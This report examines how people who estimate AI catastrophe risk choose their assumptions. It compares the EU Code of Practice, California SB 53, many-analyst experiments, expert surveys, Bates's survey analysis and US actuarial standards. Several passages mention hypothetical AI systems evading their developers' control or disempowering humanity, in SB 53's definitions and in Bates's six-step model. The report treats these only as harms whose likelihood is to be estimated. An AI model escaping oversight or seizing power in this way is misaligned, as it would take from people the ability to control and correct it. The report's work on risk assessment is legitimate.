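# Professional standards for choosing assumptions in AI risk estimates

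## Risk estimates, assumptions and professional standards

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a defined harm is, and how large it would be, over a defined period. Insurers use risk estimates to set premiums, and nuclear regulators use them to judge whether a reactor is safe enough to run. For advanced AI, the harms include large cyberattacks, attacks with biological weapons that a model helped to design, and the loss of human control over an AI system. No long record of such events exists, so anyone who estimates their likelihood must make assumptions. Competent people who make different assumptions can get very different numbers. Some professions that estimate rare disasters have written rules on which assumptions their members may defend and what they must disclose, but people who estimate the risks of AI have no agreed rules of this kind.

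### How an estimate works

The simplest risk estimate multiplies three quantities: how often something happens that could cause harm, the probability that it does cause harm, and the size of the harm when it does. Take burglary insurance. An insurer has covered 10,000 homes for five years, which makes 50,000 home-years of records. Burglars tried to break into those homes 1,000 times and got in 500 times, and the insurer paid $4,000 on average for each successful burglary. The frequency is 0.02 attempts per home per year, the probability of success is 0.5 and the harm is $4,000, so the expected loss per home per year is

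0.02 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $40.

The insurer charges $40 plus its costs and a margin. All three numbers come from its loss history, the record of past harms of the same kind. The main assumption is that the next few years will resemble the last five.

Computer security specialists use much the same arithmetic. Their best-known version is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most mature attempt to bring actuarial-style calculation to cyber risk. Its three factors are threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. The analyst gives each factor a range of values, and a computer draws at random from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

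A yearly average works for burglary but can mislead about disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $10 billion averages $10 million a year, yet a firm that can comfortably pay $10 million every year may not survive losing $10 billion. Estimators of rare disasters therefore state likelihood and size separately, along with the scenario, meaning the chain of events that leads to the harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat mapping that chain and estimating its likelihood and severity as parts of one task. They found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how likely or how severe the harm would be.

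### Structure, values and method

An assumption is anything an estimate depends on that the data do not determine. Estimators make assumptions about the structure of the risk model, its input values and the statistical method.

The risk model, which is separate from the AI model, is the structure of events and quantities that an estimator uses to calculate the result. If a cyberattack has two stages and a typical criminal group has a one in ten chance of passing each, an analyst who treats the stages as independent multiplies the two figures and gets one in a hundred. A colleague may reason that any group good enough to pass the first stage will pass the second about half the time, which gives one in twenty. The two results differ fivefold even though both analysts accept the same figure for each stage. Jackson and colleagues criticize some FAIR-style models for treating their factors as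 independent or nearly so. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of one event can depend on another, can represent the link between stages, but they require estimators to supply many more numbers.

The parameters are numbers such as the chance that a given step succeeds. A burglary insurer takes them from its records. For an AI-assisted attack, an analyst might take them from a laboratory trial, a test score or a panel of experts, and each source could suggest a different value. These differences compound when the parameters are multiplied together. If each of three factors could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest.

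The choice of method affects the estimate even when the structure and the data are fixed. If one of the 500 burglars had stolen a painting worth $1 million, while the other 499 losses still averaged $4,000, a plain average would put the loss per burglary at $5,992 and the yearly cost per home at about $60. A statistician who caps each loss at $50,000, because one freak claim is poor evidence about next year, would get about $41 per home. Both methods are respectable, but the first estimate is nearly 50% higher than the second.

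Estimators also distinguish uncertainty due to chance from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The burglary insurer expects 100 successful burglaries a year, and if burglaries occur independently, the true count will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. More study can't remove this chance variation. When the same insurer opens in a new city, it may not know whether to expect 100 burglaries or 300. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a year or two of records would reduce it. Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. Their reasons include the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build the models, by fitting billions of numbers to data without a blueprint of the result.

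Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem, since they could not wait for enough meltdowns to estimate the risk from past accidents. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined them. That method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine may fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI system, which people use for almost anything, so the estimator has to decide which failures to include.

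### Professional bodies and standards of practice

A professional body admits members to an occupation, sets standards for their work and can discipline them. A standard of practice is a written rule on how members must do, document and report a kind of work. Actuaries, who calculate premiums and reserves for insurers, work under standards of practice that cover the choice of assumptions. Such a standard is better suited to defining a defensible range than to prescribing a number, which it seldom does. A defensible range is the set of assumptions that a qualified practitioner could justify on the available evidence. The standard can also require the practitioner to explain where in the range the estimate sits.

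A standard of practice binds a person, whoever employs them. A law binds everyone within its scope, whatever their training, and the state enforces it. A technical standard concerns a product or an organisation's procedures. ISO 14971, for example, covers risk management for medical devices, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose models. A company policy binds only the company's staff, and the company can rewrite it. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish began as company policies.

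These kinds of rules can depend on one another. A legislature can require a qualified member of a profession to sign an estimate or, as California has done, require a company to follow its own policy.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The choice of assumptions now matters in practice because decision-makers want risk estimates. Businesses are asking insurers to cover losses from AI, and an insurer that sets a price for that cover has estimated the risk, even if only implicitly. Lawmakers have also begun to demand risk assessments.

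The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could do harm across the whole EU market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), offers one voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on risk estimates.

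Under that chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. For each risk, they write scenarios, use them to model the risk (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The modelling and estimation must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The result may be a probability distribution, a grid that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or a single word, with "moderate" and "critical" as suggested examples. One company could therefore report a full distribution and another only "moderate", both within the rules, and a regulator would have no way to compare them.

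In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so Jackson and colleagues are slightly unfair when they write that the Code does not define the term. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept at the time as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. Neither entry names a method, and together they tie the minimum to whatever the companies themselves have come to accept.

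The estimate also does not have to determine whether a company releases a model. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, they must define tiers by what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates to the definition. They must still take their risk analysis into account and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

Companies disclose the most to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Before putting a model on the market, a company prepares a report containing the results of its risk modelling, its estimates with a justification, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The report must explain assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. It has no separate entry for assumptions about parameters or statistical method, although a company may have to include them as information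 relevant to understanding the results. Companies must also record their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular method, and give these records to the AI Office on request. The requirement to disclose assumptions is more explicit for forecasts of capability. When a company estimates how soon it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, it must give the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

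The public gets much less information. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the results at a high level but doesn't have to include a probability.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislators fixed the harm and left the probability open. In the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

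- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Harm does not count if it comes from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government.

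An estimator can work with a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but "foreseeable and material" is harder to apply. The statute sets neither a minimum probability nor a period over which to measure it, so one developer might read the phrase as one chance in a hundred and another as one in a million.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish, and comply with, a framework describing, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models,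 every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from California's public records law. Developers do not have to state a probability or follow a particular method of estimation.

Two provisions still leave room for a professional standard. A developer's framework must describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so developers would at least have to address a recognised standard for risk estimates. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A court deciding whether a low estimate was reasonable would have little to measure it against, whereas in a lawsuit over an actuary's work it could start from the profession's own rules.

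### Guidance issued in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information about model safety that it sent the same month. Guidance on how to estimate the risk has lagged behind enforcement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist, but it does not cover estimation. Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the safety discussion at the July meeting covered monitoring after release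 and clauses that companies might invoke when a competitor deploys something unsafe. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is closer to the concerns of a professional body because it covers the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, but those evaluators test models rather than estimate how often a disaster will happen.

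The effects are already visible in biology. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that the EU's requirements leave companies considerable discretion, and that evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The last point is slightly overstated for signatories of the Code, because the AI Office can ask for their records of key decisions, although outsiders have no right to do so.

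California's implementation is at an earlier stage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote with lead writer Scott Singer, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the design choices the state still has to make. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so they may follow California's choice.

Officials who wanted to prescribe a method would also struggle to find one. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, reported in September 2026 that the field had no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling or on what best practice should involve.

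## How far estimates of AI risk differ and which choices cause it

Two experts may give different figures for an AI risk because they have seen different evidence, answered different questions or made different assumptions. Surveys rarely separate these causes. Researchers in other fields have isolated the effect of analysts' choices by giving many teams the same data and question.

### Many teams with the same data

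In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain and 3,147 referees, including how many red cards each referee had given each player. The 61 analysts came from fields such as psychology, statistics and economics, and each team chose its own method.

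The teams reported odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players with the odds for the lightest-skinned. The odds are the probability of getting a red card divided by the probability of not getting one. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, and because red cards are rare, this means the darkest-skinned players were roughly 31% more likely to get one. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not, so someone who hired one of these teams at random would have had about a three in ten chance of being told there was no clear effect.

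Of the 29 estimates, 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71. The other two, 2.88 and 2.93, had very wide margins of error, so the full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Still, the teams made very different choices, using 21 different combinations of adjustments. Twenty teams adjusted for position, because a defender may collect more red cards than a striker whatever his skin colour, while three adjusted only for the number of games played.

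Neither statistical expertise nor peer review did much to narrow the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues found a median of 1.39 among the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds and 1.30 among the rest, with about the same dispersion in each group. Before settling on its final analysis, each team received comments from about five others, who could see its method but not its result. The methods that reviewers rated highly produced a median of 1.31 and the others 1.28, again with similar dispersion.

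The teams' results differed partly because the question was ambiguous. "More likely to give red cards" can mean a raw difference between two groups of players, or that referees treat otherwise similar players differently. An analyst who wants to measure discrimination should adjust for position but leave out anything that a red card itself affects, such as goals scored, because a player who has left the pitch can't score. With the question fixed in this way, 486 reasonable versions of the analysis give a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 teams, or about 0.18 without the two highest team results. This comparison probably overstates how much a precise question reduces the spread, because the 486 versions share one view of which factors belong in the analysis, and independent teams might not have shared it. The results could also agree and still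 be wrong, because the records lacked the minutes each player spent on the pitch, and a missing factor of that kind could explain the whole effect.

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Standard Errors*, ran a larger experiment in finance. They gave 164 teams 720 million records of trading in a European share-index future, one for each side of a trade, and asked them to estimate the average yearly change in six features of the market. The standard error measures the uncertainty that comes from having only a sample of data. Menkveld and his co-authors call the extra uncertainty from analysts' choices the "non-standard error", and measured it as the width of the middle half of the teams' estimates.

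One of the six features was market efficiency, roughly how closely prices follow a random walk. The median team found that it fell by 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. Sampling error as large as a typical team reported would have produced a span of about 3.4 points. One team reported a yearly rise of 74,491%. The span was only 1.2 points for a simpler question, clients' share of trading volume. Each record was already labelled as a client's trade or the broker's own, so the teams had fewer decisions to make.

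Menkveld and colleagues then traced the spread to particular choices by running many combinations on the same data. Sampling frequency and the choice of statistical model both had large effects, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose a measure doubles on Monday and halves on Tuesday, ending where it began. The daily ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25. A team that treats 1.25 as typical daily growth will report an enormous yearly increase, while a team that averages the logarithms will report no trend.

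Whether better research appeared to produce closer agreement also depended on the analysis. *Non-Standard Errors*, a working paper by Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2021), reported that the spread of estimates was only weakly related to the teams' merits, the reproducibility of their results or their peer ratings. The later version, which used methods less sensitive to extreme results, found clearer links. The range containing the middle half of estimates was a third narrower with an increase of one standard deviation in peer rating, and a quarter narrower with the same increase in reproducibility. Stronger teams, judged by publications, seniority and experience, produced fewer extreme estimates, but the range containing the middle half of their estimates was slightly wider.

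Feedback reduced the differences between teams' estimates more than it had in the football study. The teams revised their work after comments from two reviewers, then after reading the five highest-rated papers, and finally gave an estimate without having to support it with computer code. Overall, the non-standard error fell by 47%. Some of that fall may be due to imitation, since in the last two rounds teams knew which papers had been rated highest and could move towards their results.

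The teams also underestimated how much they disagreed. Menkveld and colleagues offered cash prizes for predicting the standard deviation of the teams' estimates, and the average prediction was 72% too low. People who estimate AI risks have much less data than these teams had. A margin of error that covers only one analyst's chosen method would leave out the disagreement between analysts.

### What surveys of AI risk have found

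A recent survey of AI risks shows how much a headline number can depend on definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (summarized in GlobeNewswire, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of risk over a five-year horizon. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm.

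The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe if current trends continued without further intervention. When they assumed that governments and companies would adopt reasonable, cost-effective measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts and the definition of harm were the same in both cases. An estimator who reports one of these results without saying whether it includes those measures omits an assumption that moves 13 risks across the 10% threshold.

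Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. How well the comparison holds depends on which part of the definition the experts had in mind. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, far below the threshold of a million deaths, but it would have counted as a catastrophe because it did more than $100 billion of damage. A 10% chance of a very costly cyberattack and a 10% chance of a million deaths call for different responses, but both fall into the same class under this definition. California's statutory thresholds for deaths and financial damage are far lower.

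The researchers also warned readers not to combine the separate figures into one overall probability, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance, adding them would give 180%, which is impossible. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 were different descriptions of the same event. Readers can't tell from the survey's figures where the true probability falls between these values, because it depends on how the risks are related.

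The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament removed many of these differences in wording, but estimates still differed widely. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions about world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade one another, but the gap hardly narrowed.

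The 2025 survey's figures are more recent but can't simply replace the tournament's, because the two used different death thresholds and time horizons. The tournament's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times the survey's. A 10% chance over five years would grow to about 79% over 75 years if the risk stayed constant, though few people expect constant risk from a technology that changes every few months. The two sets of figures therefore give little evidence of whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022.

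### How "Dissolving AI Risk" got from 18.7% to 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) shows how far a headline estimate can move when the underlying opinions stay the same. Alex Bates wrote the essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The essay looks at catastrophes caused by an AGI that nobody could control. Its risk model comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and has six steps, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

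| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The system gains the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
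| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In the last two rows, the figure respondents gave when they judged the whole risk at once is higher than the one Bates got by multiplying their average answers for each part.

Bates then used the full range of answers instead of the averages. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the six numbers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the resulting estimates were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates summarised them with a best estimate of 1.6% and argued that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

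A smaller case shows the mechanism. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and that half of all experts give each step a 90% chance while the other half give it 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so an estimator who uses single values gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. An estimator who draws each answer separately gets four possible products:

| Answers drawn | Share of draws | Product |
|---|---|---|
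| Three of 90% | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Three of 10% | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. Half of the draws therefore come out below 1%, but the mean of all the draws is still 12.5%. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so using distributions spreads out the results without changing their mean.

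Bates got the 1.6% from a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives heavy weight to probabilities close to zero or one. In the small example, it turns the same draws into 3.2%. In the survey, the plain average of the 5,000 results was about 9.6%. Bates also used geometric means of odds for the earlier 18.7%, but took one for each step before multiplying. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of averaging formula and where in the calculation it is applied.

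Which average is appropriate depends on what the draws represent. If each draw is an equally likely way the world might be, probability theory requires the plain average, and an insurer who set a premium using 1.6% would charge too little. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when an estimator combines several forecasters' opinions. Bates was doing some of each, and acknowledged that either average could plausibly be defended. The essay's main advice, to look at the whole distribution, is sound whichever average one prefers.

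A more serious objection is that the method treats answers to different steps as independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, because the answers come from a single view of the world. Suppose that in the small example the same half of the experts give 90% at every step and the other half always give 10%. Half then believe the risk is 72.9% and half believe it is 0.1%, for an average of 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Drawing each step from a different person creates combinations of answers that nobody may hold. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the plain average in Bates's survey from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates recognised that the method was fragile when answers were correlated, but thought the main conclusion would hold. It does for the geometric figure, which stays below 3%, but the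 plain average ends up above the Future Fund's 15%.

The structure of the risk model also tends to produce low estimates, because it requires every step to happen and allows only one route to disaster. Bates pointed out that it also assumes people only ever build one AGI. If they built ten and each independently had a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 15%. When Bates merged steps to cut the model from six to four, extremely low results became rarer but the geometric figure barely changed.

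Finally, the survey measured the beliefs of people who read forums about AI risk, and they didn't all answer the same question. Bates found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and that only some had allowed for the possibility that another disaster would come first. When cleaning the data, Bates also chose to change answers of 100% to 99% so that the formula would work but left 99.9% alone, so a respondent who answered 100% was counted as less sure than one who answered 99.9%.

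### Which differences a standard could remove

A standard of practice could remove most of the differences that come from definitions and time horizons by requiring estimators to state deaths and financial losses separately, give the probability for a fixed period, and say what they assume governments and companies will do. The football data suggest this would be worthwhile, since fixing the question there cut the ordinary spread by about two-thirds. The standard would also stop readers from treating a five-year chance of a $100 billion loss as an update to an 80-year chance of mass death.

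The arithmetic is nearly as easy to standardize. The answers to Bates's survey support headline figures of 1.6%, 2.3%, 9.6%, 17.3%, 18.7% or 23.2%, a fourteenfold range, depending on how an estimator combines them. A standard could rule out some of these figures for particular purposes, for instance the geometric figure when calculating an expected loss. It could also require anyone who multiplies probabilities to say whether the steps are independent and to show the result if they aren't. This would not settle how the steps are actually related, which is an empirical question.

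Rules about definitions or formulas would not close the gap in the tournament, where participants answered the same questions over the same period and the AI experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A standard could, however, make the source of disagreement easier to see by requiring estimators to publish a figure for each step. In Bates's survey, the product of the steps was 29.6% for self-described experts and 18.7% for all respondents. If the experts had given the full group's answer on a single step, whether a misbehaving system could go on to overpower humanity, their product would have been about 22%, so that step accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. A regulator who knows this can ask specifically for evidence about containment.

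It is harder to say why the experts are more worried. They may know something that others don't, or people who were already worried may be more likely to become experts. Bates favoured the second explanation, but the survey couldn't test it, and the same doubt applies to any panel of specialists in AI risk.

Even the experiments with shared data left much unexplained. In the football study, expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings did not account for the spread. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues reproduced a spread of about the right size from a few recorded choices, but those choices poorly predicted the number any particular team reported. There appears to be no equivalent experiment for AI risk that gives many teams the same evidence and the same defined harm and has them record each assumption as they make it. Until someone runs one, nobody can say how much of the disagreement about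 AI risk would remain after a standard fixed the definitions and the arithmetic.

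## How actuarial standards govern the choice of assumptions

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board, part of the American Academy of Actuaries, publishes the profession's rules as Actuarial Standards of Practice. The standards most relevant to rare disasters are No. 56 on modelling, No. 25 on the weight given to limited data, No. 41 on communications and No. 39 on catastrophe losses.

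None of the four standards prescribes a number. According to The Actuary's *The Life of an ASOP*, the board writes principles that allow a range of appropriate practice and never replace professional judgement, and it treats disclosure as the main way actuaries show compliance. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, the standards are also meant to guide practice rather than just record what practitioners already do.

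The verbs in an actuarial standard determine how binding each provision is. An actuary who omits something they "should" do departs from the standard. If they "should consider" a step, they must think about it, while "may" only gives permission.

### No. 56: choosing and testing assumptions

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, adopted in 2019, applies to all actuarial work in which a model's output matters to someone who will rely on it. The board uses "assumption" to mean an explicit input to a model. It treats the model's structure separately and says the actuary should assess whether that structure suits the model's purpose.

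The board lists sources of evidence for the inputs roughly in order of preference. Suppose an actuary must estimate how likely an insurer is to lose more than $100 million next year to cyberattacks that use AI. The insurer's own claims come first, adjusted for whatever has changed since. If those are too few or no longer relevant, the actuary turns to claims from the wider industry, again with adjustments. Expectations about the future come next, including any inferred from market prices, followed by other relevant information. A laboratory trial of a model's hacking skill would probably belong in this last group.

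The actuary only has to consider these sources, and decides which are relevant and reliable enough to use. One actuary could treat ten years of data on attacks by human hackers as a fair guide to attacks by AI agents, another could discard the data, and both could still comply with the standard.

The actuary must also judge whether the assumptions are reasonable in combination. If a risk model multiplies five factors and the actuary has set each one 50% too high, the result is about 7.6 (1.5<sup>5</sup>) times the correct value. Each factor might seem reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time could miss the error.

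The rules on uncertainty are weaker. An actuary "may consider using a range of assumptions" but can also use a single set. The actuary must test the model enough to show that it reasonably represents its subject, but sensitivity analysis and comparison with an alternative model are both optional. An actuary can therefore comply without learning how much a colleague's answer would differ, and the finance experiment described earlier suggests that most would underestimate the difference.

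ASOP No. 56 requires the actuary's report to disclose the model's purpose, its material limitations and known weaknesses, any material inconsistencies among the assumptions, and the extent of reliance on experts or on other people's models. It doesn't require the results of a sensitivity analysis. If one doubtful parameter could triple the estimate, the actuary would probably have to mention it as a known weakness, but wouldn't have to report the tripled figure.

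An actuary who relies on experts may also consider whether they disagree in ways that matter, and whether the science behind their expertise "is likely to produce useful models for the intended purpose". The second question would be hard to answer for AI catastrophe. A negative answer would not automatically stop the actuary from using the experts' figures.

The board took years to agree on even these flexible rules, publishing four drafts of No. 56 between 2013 and 2018 and receiving 139 comment letters. It also tried to write a separate standard on assumptions for all fields. The first draft, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Setting Assumptions* (2016), had sections on deficient data and on alternative assumptions and sensitivity. The board abandoned the project in June 2022, after three drafts. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Votes to Discontinue Development of Proposed Setting Assumptions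 ASOP* (2022) gives as reasons that the text duplicated No. 56 and other standards, that the standards for particular fields were often more comprehensive, and that commenters disagreed about whether actuaries needed the new standard. The second reason suggests that a standard for one kind of AI harm, such as cyberattacks, could be more useful than a standard for AI risk in general.

### No. 25: how much weight to give limited data

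Actuaries use "credibility" to mean the predictive value they attach to a set of data. When an insurer has some claims of its own but too few to rely on, an actuary can blend them with other experience:

estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (comparison rate)

Z is a weight between 0 and 1. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), which is standard No. 25, includes an appendix describing several ways to set it. The oldest begins by asking how many claims would deserve full weight. If claims occur independently and the expected number is n, the actual number typically varies by about √n. An actuary might want it to fall within 5% of n nine times out of ten. Nine-tenths of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so

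1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n ≈ 1,082.

With fewer claims than that, Z is the square root of the actual number divided by 1,082.

Suppose an insurer has had 50 cyber claims in 2,000 company-years of cover, a rate of 2.5% a year, and the rate across the market is 1.5%. The weight on the insurer's own rate, Z, is √(50/1,082), or about 0.21, and the blended estimate is 1.7%. An actuary who accepts a 10% margin of error needs only 271 claims for full weight, which raises Z to 0.43 and the estimate to 1.9%. The board does not prescribe the margin or the formula, and it accepts a weight that the actuary has chosen without a rigorous mathematical model.

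A disaster that has never happened has produced no claims, so this formula gives the insurer's own record no weight and the estimate depends entirely on the comparison data. Those data should come from risks with similar characteristics. If they don't, and the actuary can't adjust them to be similar, the actuary should not use them. The board recognises that sometimes no suitable comparison exists, in which case the actuary should use professional judgement, taking account of any direct experience. An actuary estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control would have to rely on judgement almost immediately, and No. 25 contains no further instructions.

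The disclosure rule in No. 25 is also weak. Actuaries should disclose their credibility procedures and any material changes to them "whenever appropriate in the actuary's professional judgment". The choice of weight matters most when data are scarce, yet the standard lets the actuary decide whether to disclose it. The general rules on reports in No. 41 partly make up for this.

### No. 41: what the actuary must tell the user

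Under the Actuarial Standards Board's standard No. 41, *Actuarial Communications* (2010), an actuary's report should describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough that another actuary qualified in the same field "could make an objective appraisal of the reasonableness" of the work. The second actuary doesn't have to agree with the first. The EU's Code allows "moderate" as a risk estimate, but a report that gave only that word, without the methods, assumptions and data behind it, would not meet this standard.

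Readers can hold the actuary responsible for any material assumption that the report does not attribute to someone else. An AI developer might, for example, hire an actuary and insist on a 1% chance that an attack succeeds, when the actuary thinks 5% would be reasonable. The actuary may use the 1% but should disclose that the developer chose it, why the developer did so, and that it conflicts significantly with the actuary's own judgement. An actuary who can't assess the figure without substantial extra work should disclose that instead. No. 41 does not require the actuary in either case to calculate what the result would have been with a better figure.

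Actuaries have a lighter duty when a law specifies the assumption. The actuary identifies the law and the assumption and states that the report complies, but does not have to comment on whether the assumption is reasonable unless another standard requires it. A regulator might prescribe a reference case for AI risk, meaning a fixed set of assumptions for every estimator to run. If it wanted estimators to report when those assumptions had become outdated, it would have to require them to comment on whether the assumptions were reasonable.

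Actuaries can depart from any of the standards discussed here and still comply, provided they state the "nature, rationale, and effect" of any material departure. An actuary who used a model without testing it, for instance, would have to disclose this, justify it and explain how it affected the result. This lets actuaries deal with problems the board didn't foresee, and lets readers see when they have departed from the standards. It works less well when the actuary judges a departure to be immaterial, because the statement is then not required.

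The standard also has limits that would matter for public risks. Actuaries identify the report's "intended users" themselves and have no duty to communicate with anyone else. They may leave out some of the usual content if circumstances justify it, although this is harder to defend if the report is widely distributed. An actuary who is not independent should disclose any relevant information that isn't already apparent, but may still do the work.

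The Actuarial Standards Board is revising ASOP No. 41. Its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* page lists a third draft, which the board published in March 2026 with a comment deadline of 1 June. The changes include a longer discussion of disclosures, according to the board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41*.

### No. 39: from past losses to catastrophe models

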